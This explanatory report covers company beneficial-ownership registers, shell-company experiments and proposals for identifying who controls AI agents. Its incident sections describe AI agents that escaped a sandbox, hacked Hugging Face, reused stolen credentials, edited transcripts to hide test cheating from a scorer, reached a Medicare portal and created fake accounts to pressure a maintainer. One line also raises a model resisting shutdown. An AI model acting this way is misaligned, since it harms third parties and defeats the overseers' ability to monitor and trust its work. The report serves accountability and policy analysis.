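effect = (change in purchases from havens) − (change in purchases from elsewhere)

For example, if average monthly purchases fell from ten to five for the havens and from three to two for the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of four. Subtracting the others' fall removes the effect of anything that affected all foreign buyers equally, such as higher interest rates.

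The average haven's companies bought about 3.6 fewer properties a month than this comparison predicts, worth £4.8 million. Over the period to the end of 2023, that comes to roughly £5.6 billion. Without five of the havens, including Jersey and the British Virgin Islands, the total is only £550 million, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Sanctions on Russia began at almost the same time and could have produced the same pattern. The researchers therefore removed the havens most popular with Russians from the analysis one by one. For most measures, they could drop 10 to 13 before the result stopped being statistically significant. Purchases also kept falling after the register opened in August 2022, by which time the first shock of the war had passed.

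The researchers found no rush to sell among existing owners. The stock of property held through havens fell by only about 5% relative to other foreign holdings. They also found no strong evidence that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies. However, their data would miss a buyer who put a flat in a cousin's name, because the Land Registry files they used cover only companies.

Nominees may explain why so few owners left. Haven companies looked more open than the rest on paper. Of those that had filed ownership information, 73% led to a named person or a British company, compared with 66% elsewhere. When Collin and colleagues removed suspected nominees, the haven figure fell to 42% while the other barely changed. Their test is crude because it mainly discards anyone who gives an address in a tax haven, including real owners who live there. Even so, a drop that large suggests that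 many haven companies had named nominees.

### The American cash-buyer orders

The United States had tried something similar, with less apparent effect. From 2016, the Treasury's FinCEN required companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage to identify their beneficial owners. The orders began in Manhattan and Miami and eventually covered 21 counties. In an earlier study, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi found no evidence that companies bought fewer homes as a result.

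Published estimates disagree, as Hundtofte and Rantala had concluded that such purchases fell under the same orders. Researchers have to identify from property records which buyers were companies paying cash, then choose other counties for comparison. Different choices can produce different results, so the American evidence only weakly supports either side.

If the orders did have little effect, secrecy is a likely reason. FinCEN did not publish the names and rarely shared them even with other law enforcement agencies, whereas anyone can search the British register. Collin and colleagues think that buyers in Britain feared journalists and campaigners more than they feared Companies House. They acknowledge that they cannot test this, and the two programmes differed in other ways. For example, the American orders covered only some counties, so a buyer could avoid them by buying in a neighbouring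 county.

### Passports and personal codes

Britain eventually began to check the people on its company register. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before they take up the post, and new controllers within 14 days. Existing directors and controllers got a transition period of about a year. Most people use a government app that reads a biometric passport, or pay an authorised firm to do the check. Each person then receives a code that links them to every company role they hold.

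A year later, *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reported that about 90% of live companies had complied. Companies House had verified people in more than 12 million appointments and corrected personal data more than 75,000 times, about once for every 160 appointments. It also identified 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controllers.

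By the end of June 2026, 55% of directors had reported a verified identity, but only 42% of controllers had (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). Geary's firm sells identity checks, but the figures come from Companies House.

The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes the agency's first convictions under the new rules, which involved three directors of two companies. Nobody accused them of hiding an owner. Two had continued to act as directors without verifying their identities, and the third had verified his own but let an unverified colleague carry on. The court fined them £80, £166 and £307, plus costs, for these and late-filing offences.

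Research published by the UK government (2024) estimated the value of a better register, and Companies House quotes a benefit of £210 million to £400 million a year from verifying every identity. These figures reflect how users of the register expected the reforms to affect their work, and do not measure crime prevented.

### A real person who isn't in charge

The friend who holds all the shares on the developer's behalf would pass this check as easily as a bank's. He would get a personal code, and the register would list him, with his identity verified, as the owner of a company he has never run. The entry would still be false, but a bank clerk might trust it more.

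The entries that Global Witness and later researchers complained about fall into several types, and an identity check would help with only some of them:

| Entry | Does an identity check catch it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Duck, a name fraudsters have really used | Yes | |
| A stolen identity | Usually, if the check compares faces | |
| A friend who agreed to be named | No | Bank access, a power of attorney, an interview about the business |
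| "No controller" | No, as there is nobody to check | The company's list of shareholders |
| An ineligible foreign company | No | A list of approved stock exchanges |
| A trustee who follows someone's wishes | No | The letter of wishes |
| Companies that own each other in a circle | No | A short computer program |

Two of the failures in the table would be easy to fix with software, and Global Witness found thousands of examples using data that Companies House already had. The friend and the trustee take a lot of work to catch because the proof is in somebody's private files. Investigating each of the 12 million verified appointments for one hour would occupy about 7,000 full-time Companies House staff for a year.

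Advani and colleagues recommend copying the tax authority, which investigates suspicious cases and also audits some taxpayers at random. Random audits would show how common false entries are. Thoroughly investigating 1,000 randomly chosen companies would estimate the share with a false controller to within about three percentage points, provided the investigators could tell when a named controller was a front.

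Identity checks do make some fronts easier to find. In 2018, Global Witness struggled to tell whether two entries with similar names referred to the same person, because the register gave only a month and year of birth, and people often used different addresses. A personal code should remove that problem for Companies House, which could then take an afternoon to list everyone who controls 50 companies. The code won't help identify a front who lends his name only once.

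### The American register that came and went

The United States chose a confidential register and then abandoned most of it. Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 to fight crime committed through anonymous shell companies. Reporting to FinCEN began three years later and was supposed to cover about 32 million companies.

According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, federal judges in Texas blocked the rule nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025. It came back into force on 18 February 2025. Twelve days later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the rule against American citizens or companies, and the exemption followed on 26 March. That December, a federal appeals court upheld the Act itself.

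On 11 August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption for US companies permanent. About 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, roughly one for every 1,600 companies originally covered, and they need not name their American owners. FinCEN will also delete the information it holds on American companies and on anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues. It plans to do this only once, and will not delete information about Americans from filings made after 10 February 2027.

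The Treasury's main reason for removing the reporting duty was cost. In *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (U.S. Treasury, 2026), Secretary Scott Bessent calls the duty a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners" and says that removing it does not compromise national security. The Treasury relied on a clause in the Act that lets it exempt any class of companies if collecting their data would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" against crime.

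Critics reply that the exemption covers the very companies the Act was written for. The wording of the rule supports them, because the exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. If the developer lives abroad and sets up his shell company in Delaware, it is an American company and reports nothing. He has to be named if he instead registers a Jersey company in New York, so an owner who wants to avoid being named can form the company in the United States.

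The Treasury's argument about the burden is stronger, since most of the 32 million companies had nothing to hide. The study of the cash-buyer orders also supports the Treasury somewhat, because it suggests that a secret list officials rarely use may deter few people. But the full register operated for little more than a year, interrupted by court orders, so there was hardly time to find out whether it was useful. Deleting the data will make that harder to find out later, and will also remove statements that prosecutors might have shown to be false.

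American banks still have to ask new corporate customers who their beneficial owners are. FinCEN relaxed this duty too in February 2026. A bank may now skip the question when an existing customer opens another account, unless the bank has reason to doubt the earlier answer or its own risk procedures require a new check. The Act requires FinCEN to revise the banks' rule, so further changes are coming.

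### The same weaknesses in a register of agents

Judging by the British property register, most operators would register their agents if marketplaces refused to deal with unregistered ones, since they would otherwise lose business. Those with something to hide would look for the answer that reveals least, which for agents might be "no human principal". Some designs already allow this answer, including Drake's, which makes a human operator optional. A registry that accepts it should at least require an explanation and the name of someone it can reach, as the EU will for companies that cannot name an owner.

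Larkmoor could also use the trustees' argument. It might register itself as the principal of the hundreds of agents it runs for paying customers and say that no single customer controls the firm. But if the supplement maker tells one agent what to write, it controls that agent, however little influence it has over Larkmoor. The question on the form therefore has to be about who controls the individual agent.

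Cross-checking a registry of agents against providers' records will be difficult unless both use the same customer number. Companies House and the Land Registry had no identifier in common, so Advani and colleagues had to match company names, which contained spelling mistakes. When they searched by hand for 100 companies that their software had failed to match, they found 13 on the register. With a shared customer number, the registry could find an agent whose principal on file is Petrie but whose bills go to Larkmoor. It could also reject registrations in which two agents each claim to act for the other.

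Outsiders found most of the faults in the British registers, because anyone could download the data. The designs for agent IDs rule out public downloads to protect principals' privacy, and European court rulings also make bulk publication of individuals' names unlikely. An agent registry would therefore have to look for its own mistakes, which Companies House made little effort to do until Parliament gave it new powers.

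Fines would have to be larger or much easier to collect. With a one in four chance of getting caught, a fine of $137,000 per account would deter Larkmoor only if Larkmoor had to pay it. At the British collection rate of 14 fines in 444, the fine would have to be more than $4 million per account. A registry might do better to take a deposit in advance, similar to the surety bond that Werbach proposes for his top tier.

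A register also depends on continued government support. Britain's property register was delayed for six years until a war prompted the government to act, and one American administration ended reporting for nearly all companies through an exemption clause Congress had written into the Act. A register of agents would face the same complaint that honest businesses do the paperwork while criminals ignore it or lie. Its supporters could make repeal harder by writing narrower exemptions and requiring the registry to keep old entries for a fixed number of years, so that investigators could still use them after a change of policy.

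## Whether intermediaries know whom they serve

An intermediary has an advantage over a register because it deals with the customer directly. It can ask for a passport, see whose card pays the bill and turn the customer away. Most proposals for exposing accounts like Petrie's rely at some point on a marketplace, bank or provider that knows its customer. Political scientists have tested whether company-formation agents, which set up companies for clients, know who those clients are.

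### Shopping for an untraceable company

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe an experiment in which they posed as customers. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 formation agents and law firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his business confidential. He asked what it would cost and, in nearly every version of the email, which identity documents the firm required. The researchers never bought a company. When a firm answered, they thanked it and said their needs had been met.

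They counted a reply as compliant if the firm demanded a certified copy of an official photo ID, usually a passport. A reply was partially compliant if the firm asked for weaker proof, and non-compliant if it asked for nothing. By this standard, Petrie's marketplace, which took a plain scan of her passport, would be partially compliant.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any. One American firm wrote that it needed only the name of the new company.

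The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking for ID. It is 1 divided by the share of emails that produce such an offer, so a share of 5% gives a count of 20. A higher count means untraceable companies are harder to get.

| Where the firm was | Dodgy Shopping Count |
|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 |
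| Developing countries | 12 |
| Rich countries | 7.8 |
| United States, separate sample | 10.9 |

The American figure looks better than it should, because 77% of emails to American firms went unanswered. Of the American firms that replied, 41.5% asked for no ID, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 American firms met the full standard.

Tax havens did best at checking identity, which surprised the researchers. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered to set up a company without ID, while firms in Delaware were among the most willing in the United States. The property developer would therefore have found it easier to stay anonymous in Delaware than in Jersey. The researchers point out that poorer countries also did better than rich ones, so the checks cannot be very expensive. They attribute the poor results in rich countries to unwillingness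 to enforce the rules.

Official assessments predicted these results poorly. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the behaviour of 1,639 firms in 176 countries with FATF's grades for those countries. The grade for company ownership rules explained less than 4% of the variation in how firms behaved, and the grades for two related rules on customer checks explained almost none.

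### Corruption, terrorism and the taxman

The researchers randomly varied the wording of the emails to find out what made firms more careful. In the ordinary version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. In the corruption version, he came from a country like Uzbekistan and advised on government purchasing. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned FATF's rules, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

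The table gives results for the international sample as a percentage of emails sent. The remaining emails led to a refusal or a request for weaker ID.

| Version | Offered a company without ID | Demanded certified ID | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| FATF's rules | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Rules and penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
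| Corruption | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

Reminding firms of the rules made almost no difference, so ignorance was probably not the problem. A customer who looked corrupt got an untraceable company as easily as a Swedish customer did. A customer who looked like a possible financier of terrorism had more difficulty, but would still have got one after about 18 tries.

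Findley and colleagues conclude that the corruption version made firms less likely to demand certified ID. Most of that drop came from firms that did not reply. Among those that did, 34% demanded certified ID in the ordinary version and 33% in the corruption version. So the firms that replied treated the two customers almost identically, although FATF's rules require more scrutiny of the riskier one. The offer of extra money reduced the figure to 28%, but with only 191 replies, chance may explain some of the drop.

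Threats had a similar effect in the United States. When the email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, enforces disclosure, the share of firms offering a company without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. But fewer firms replied, and among those that did, the share fell only from 41% to 38%. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, also report that mentioning terrorism or the IRS reduced both anonymous offers and compliance. The threat seems to have made some firms avoid the customer instead of checking him. (Comparisons among repliers are less reliable than the main results, because different kinds of firm may have answered different emails.)

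Caution does not explain most of the silence. The researchers later sent the silent firms a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business, and more than nine in ten ignored that too.

Allred and colleagues found that firms in tax havens became more compliant when an email mentioned international law, while firms elsewhere hardly reacted. Reminding firms of the law may work only where they expect someone to enforce it.

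### A repeat ten years later, and a test of banks

The experiment took place around 2011, before Britain opened its ownership register. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports on a second round in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Offers to set up a company without asking for ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers call the comparison tentative, because they searched for firms more thoroughly in the second round and some of the earlier firms had closed. Still, the results show no sign that ten years of new rules made an untraceable company harder to buy.

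A company is of little use without a bank account, so the researchers also tested banks. This time they set up 12 real shell companies, in places ranging from California to Papua New Guinea. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes how they asked 5,000 banks, and 7,000 firms that arrange accounts, to accept the companies as customers.

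In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, except that they more often refused or did not reply when there was a risk of terrorist financing. The companies' stated annual revenue also made little difference, although it varied from $500,000 to $30 million. The researchers suggest that banks follow the same routine whoever the customer is.

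In the early results, about a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's passport would have been enough. This matters more for accounts like Petrie's, because Petrie could supply such a passport.

The experiments relied on a first email, which shows only what a firm says it will require. A bank might look more closely before it opens the account. The experiments also measured only the easy check, which the developer's friend would pass with his own passport.

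### Accounts that AI ran, and who noticed

The evidence on AI-run accounts consists of individual cases, as there is no equivalent experiment. In the best-known early case, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts passed as human between late 2024 and early 2025, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The researchers said they had reviewed the comments by hand before posting them.

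The forum's moderators learned about the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers told them, and informed users the following month. Reddit then banned the accounts. Its chief lawyer said the company had detected many of them as fake. But detecting a fake account does not identify who runs it, and the moderators learned who ran these accounts from the researchers' message.

In another case the provider noticed first. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that an operation selling political influence to several clients had used Claude to run more than 100 invented people on Facebook and X. Claude wrote for them and decided when each should comment, share or like a post. Either social network could have caught individual accounts, but Anthropic could see that the same customer was behind them. Larkmoor's provider is in a similar position. Anthropic thought the methods resembled those of state-backed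 campaigns but could not confirm a link to any government. It did not publicly name the operator, and the clients remained unidentified.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It knew who the operator was and had enough information to replay the scenario afterwards. The maintainer had no such record, and the accounts used made-up names.

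### The intruders at Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the most fully documented case. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software, and then broke into Hugging Face.

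*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to the review, the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because it might detect that they had cheated.

The agents also used other people's names. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Hugging Face's account records could therefore point to people who had nothing to do with the attack, as Cash App's records pointed to Amanda Smith. Some of the traffic also passed through a container (a small rented computing environment) belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, so an investigator who traced the internet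 address would have reached another innocent party.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company still did not know which model had powered the agents behind the intrusion, even after using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its own AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence looked like an attack. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and the analysis took hours instead of days.

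The two companies' knowledge developed like this:

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, and they let it continue |
| 5 July | | Staff find that someone has taken over Artifactory, and shut it down |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its main systems | Does not know |
| 16 July | Announces the intrusion, model unknown | |
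| 17 July | Receives a question from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | Another alert, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and reports them |

Stolen credentials linked the attack to OpenAI. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face then reported that its evidence also included the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an account at a third company where the agents had stored files.

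Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, but it learned the source by talking to OpenAI, seven days after the intrusion ended and four days after announcing it. If OpenAI had not followed up its own alert, Hugging Face might have taken much longer to find the source, although the server's name would have been a good clue once somebody recognised it.

An internal OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and the company acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he was not sure why any leading AI company wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs.

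OpenAI could not tell many of the test runs apart by their Artifactory logins alone, because they used the same credential. Forlini reports that the agents edited the transcripts of their earlier actions to hide cheating from the scorer. Records that an agent can alter are poor evidence of what it did. Matching records from two companies are more convincing, because someone would have to falsify both in the same way.

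METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, and its own report left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

The breach of an Australian government website shows how much depends on the provider reporting the incident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

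*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. OpenAI presumably linked the activity to its agent through records of its own research, since the company informed the government and not the other way round.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that also reveal delays in Canberra. The full extent of the breach was still uncertain when the government disclosed it in late September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

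If the agent had belonged to an ordinary customer, OpenAI would probably have deleted the logs long before those 84 days had passed.

In another case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, which quoted unnamed employees who had known about the agents for weeks. The people who knew worked for the operator, so better logs would have helped the wiki's owners only if OpenAI had chosen to share them.

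### What providers and cloud companies ask of customers

In all three OpenAI cases, the provider was also the operator, so it did not need to check a customer's identity. For an outside customer such as Larkmoor, a provider has to rely on what the customer submits when opening an account.

Cloud companies rent out computers, including those people use to run downloaded AI models. An ordinary cloud account typically requires an email address, a phone number and a payment card. American law does not generally require cloud companies or AI providers to verify who their customers are, as it does banks.

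The United States came close to requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose such rules in January 2021, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The department published a proposal for both in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers. Their foreign resellers would have had to run similar checks.

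Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. Trump's 2021 order remained in place, but the department had not issued a final rule by then. The proposal was aimed at foreign customers, so most of it would not have applied to Larkmoor if Larkmoor were an American company.

Some providers ask for more than the law requires. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves before using some of its advanced models through their own software. A person has to show a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return repeatedly under new company names, although any employee with a passport can pass the check.

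Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents show ID before renting AI chips. They are less keen on extending customer checks throughout the economy to keep rogue agents away from money, because they expect such checks to be onerous and hard to apply effectively or evenly.

Larkmoor would probably pass any of these checks honestly, since it is a real firm with a real payment card. Its provider could know the firm's owners, office address and bank, and Petrie's clients would still believe they had hired Petrie.

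### The link that was missing

The provider's records were the most useful link in these cases. The provider used them to uncover the influence operation without outside help. In the Hugging Face case, they were useful only in combination with the victim's evidence. The two sets of records could be matched through a stolen credential, a long random string that both companies had stored for their own reasons. It served the same purpose as a canary, although nobody had planted it as one.

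Victims had no routine way to ask providers to search for such a string. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking about the safety of its own data. If Hugging Face could have sent the stolen credentials to every major provider on 16 July, a search might have found the source that day. The search would have had to include OpenAI's internal research runs, which were the source of the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. A system built to trace paying customers could easily leave those runs out.

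Identity documents did not make the link in any of these cases. They may still be useful, because checks may deter people who would otherwise have become cases. But the cases suggest that, before collecting more identity documents, a provider should make sure that it can search its logs and that somebody answers when a victim calls.

These cases are known only because somebody traced the accounts or confessed, so they cannot show how often tracing fails. There are signs that untraced agents exist. Fortune reports that Anthropic did not find three incidents of its own, in which its AI had behaved similarly, until it went back to look after the Hugging Face breach. The operators most likely to be missing from these cases are careful ones like Larkmoor, whose agent does not break into anything and gives nobody a reason to investigate.

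The shell company experiment avoided this problem because the researchers knew how many emails they had sent. A similar test could work for AI-run accounts. Volunteers could lend their names to agents on marketplaces that had agreed to take part, and the staff who check accounts would not be told which accounts were in the test. Researchers could then count how many of these accounts the marketplaces noticed and how many the providers could trace to the right operator.

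## What counts as control when an AI makes the decisions

In each of these cases an organisation had deployed the agent, even if the agent later did things nobody had asked for. Ownership rules similarly assume that some human ultimately decides what a company does. The Tax Justice Network questioned that assumption in May 2025 by describing four ways in which AI might set up or run a company.

### Four companies and the tests they pass

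In the simplest case, a man uses AI to invent a person and forge that person's documents, then registers a company in that person's name. In another, he has AI choose the names and countries of many companies and file the paperwork. The Tax Justice Network compares these companies to shelf companies, which people form in advance and then sell. In both cases the man still makes the decisions, so the usual test of control covers him if anyone can find him.

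The other two cases are harder. In the first, a founder sets up a company and lets an AI run it. In the second, someone asks an AI to make money, and the AI forms companies by itself without giving that person any shares.

| | Who owns it? | Who controls it? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI invents the owner | On paper, someone who doesn't exist | The man | The man |
| AI files the paperwork | The man, unless he uses nominees | The man | The man |
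| A founder lets AI run the company | The founder | Disputed | The founder, if he takes the profits |
| AI forms and runs the company | Perhaps no human | No human | Whoever gets the money, if anyone does |

The Tax Justice Network argues that a founder who has no technical background and only paid for an AI's services has no real influence over the company, and so doesn't control it. It says he is still in control if he programs the company with fixed rules, such as buying gold below one price and selling it above another. The problem arises when the AI acts with "substantial autonomy", in ways that even its developers can't always predict.

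A founder who lets an AI run his company still controls it if he can switch the AI off or give it new instructions. He is much like a majority shareholder who never attends a meeting but can replace the directors. British law counts a right to control even if nobody uses it. The founder would lose control only by giving up those powers, for instance by locking the company's money into software that nobody can change.

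Since April 2026, an AI agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set the prices and hired the staff at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The shop is an experiment, and the people who launched it can presumably end it.

The Tax Justice Network compares a company that an AI forms for itself to two companies that own each other, so that no human appears in the chain of ownership. Investigators can still find a person who set up two such companies, because that person runs the bank accounts and signs the contracts. If an AI does all this, they will find no person behind the company and no human manager to put on file instead.

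### Looking for whoever benefits

The Tax Justice Network would extend the definition of a beneficial owner to include any human who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already counts benefits such as the right to receive dividends. Registries would have to collect details of assets, bank accounts and payments as well as passports. The group also wants at least one beneficiary to be liable for any harm, which would weaken limited liability, the rule that owners can lose only what they put into a company.

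"Benefit" needs a narrower definition to be workable. Suppose an AI-run shop takes in $10,000 a month. It pays $6,000 for computing power and $1,000 to a woman who packs parcels, and saves $3,000 to expand. The cloud company and the packer both benefit, but neither controls the shop. Counting only people who receive dividends would exclude them, but it would also exclude everyone else, because the shop pays none. A better test is who could claim the savings if the shop closed. That would be the shareholder if the company has a human one, but there may be no such person if an AI formed the company for itself.

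The proposal works as long as some human wants to take money out. The Tax Justice Network expects this to remain common while people use AI to their own advantage, which seems right for fraud. The proposal fails if the AI keeps the profits or sends them to a stranger who doesn't know where they come from.

### A human who has to turn up

Andres Knobel, who wrote the Tax Justice Network's analysis, proposed a different remedy three months later in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025). ACAMS is an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, and the column carries a disclaimer that the views are his own. He imagines someone who asks an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to sell the shoe to test its appeal, so it forms a company and opens a bank account under a false identity. The person who asked for the design may not know about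 the company or the account.

Knobel doubts that penalties would deter an AI agent, since it can't go to prison. He would require every company to have at least one human who proves in person that they exist, for example at a police station or bank. That person would be liable if nobody else was involved. Countries could require this person to be a local resident and have a licensed professional confirm the check. The check would be repeated whenever ownership changed, because an agent could otherwise buy a shelf company. Knobel would suspend online company formation until officials can trust video checks.

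This requirement would give victims someone to sue, but Knobel himself notes that an agent could remotely hire a nominee to open a company in person. Petrie would probably do this for $150. She would then be liable for a company she couldn't control, and she couldn't pay much if it harmed anyone. The requirement would achieve more if the human also had to be able to stop the AI and officials occasionally tested that ability.

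Open Ownership, which helps governments build ownership registers, proposes less change in *Predictions and facts*. It would keep the rule that a beneficial owner must be human, and would verify both the person's identity and their status as owner. It knew of no AI that owned and controlled a company without human involvement. Knobel suspects that such companies may already exist unnoticed, since few countries have public registers, but nobody seems to have looked for them systematically.

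Open Ownership also points to a cross-border problem. Wyoming recognises some "algorithmically managed" organisations as legal entities. If one of them can own shares in a foreign company, the registrar in that company's country may trace the ownership to Wyoming and find software instead of a person.

### Which AI did it?

These proposals all try to identify a human. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identification, and they think the law also needs thick identification, which picks out one lasting AI actor among its copies and helpers, because the principal cannot prevent some harms. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be absurd if the law could punish only Walmart, because the employee knew the plan and could easily have stopped it.

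Their story about a home internet connection shows why thick identification is difficult. The assistant, Claude, and its seventeen copies could count as one actor because they started out identical, or as 18 because each has its own task and memory. Other companies' models also contributed to the plan, so an investigator could blame a model, a single running copy or the whole group. Tracing the hardware doesn't resolve this, because even one conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

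Arbel and colleagues argue that AIs should count as one actor if they share a goal and as several if their goals are separate. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both to deter them.

This rule makes sense for punishment, but logs don't record goals, so an investigator may be unable to prove which AI did it. The uncertainty already affects AI companies. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers that training produces), partly because a model might misbehave to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that preserving weights won't help if the actor that wants to survive is a single conversation or a swarm.

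Finding the human is often easier than identifying the AI system. If all 18 copies of Claude ran on one customer's account, an investigator can start with that customer, whether the copies count as one system or many. If the AI helpers belong to different customers, the investigator has to know which helper did what before choosing whom to pursue.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues hope to solve both problems with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owner would give the company's digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. The law would ignore anything done in the A-corp's name without the certificate. Someone with a valid signed contract could then sue the A-corp without working out which AI had signed.

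Their argument that this would also produce thick identity goes as follows:

1. An AI needs resources for almost any long-term goal, especially computing power, and it would hold them through an A-corp.
2. An AI manager would therefore share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and would check on them.
3. A-corps that chose badly would lose their assets and fail.
4. The survivors would each act like a single agent with consistent goals. They would avoid breaking the law, because damages would cost them resources.

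AI safety researchers usually see this appetite for resources as a danger, whereas Arbel and colleagues want to use it as leverage. But they assume that the AIs care about something beyond the current task. An agent that finishes its work in an hour has nothing to lose from a court judgment a year later. Eliminating badly run A-corps also takes time, and they could harm many people before they fail.

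An online simulation lets sceptics watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. This is some evidence that models can respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that an agent in the middle of a long task would think about a lawsuit nobody had mentioned.

Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that AI is only a tool by noting that an agent planning a poetry reading chooses a venue and guests its user never considered. They think it is simplest to call these choices decisions, and they take no position on whether the AI is conscious. They also respond to Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar who wants to ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. One worry is that such companies would move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require the companies to register before they get access to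 American markets and computing power. This is more convincing for large businesses than for Larkmoor's agent, which could write about vitamins on a rented computer.

Hadfield and colleagues are less sure that AI needs legal personality. Existing law on negligence, property and companies may be enough, and people might use a new kind of company to shift their liability to an AI agent.

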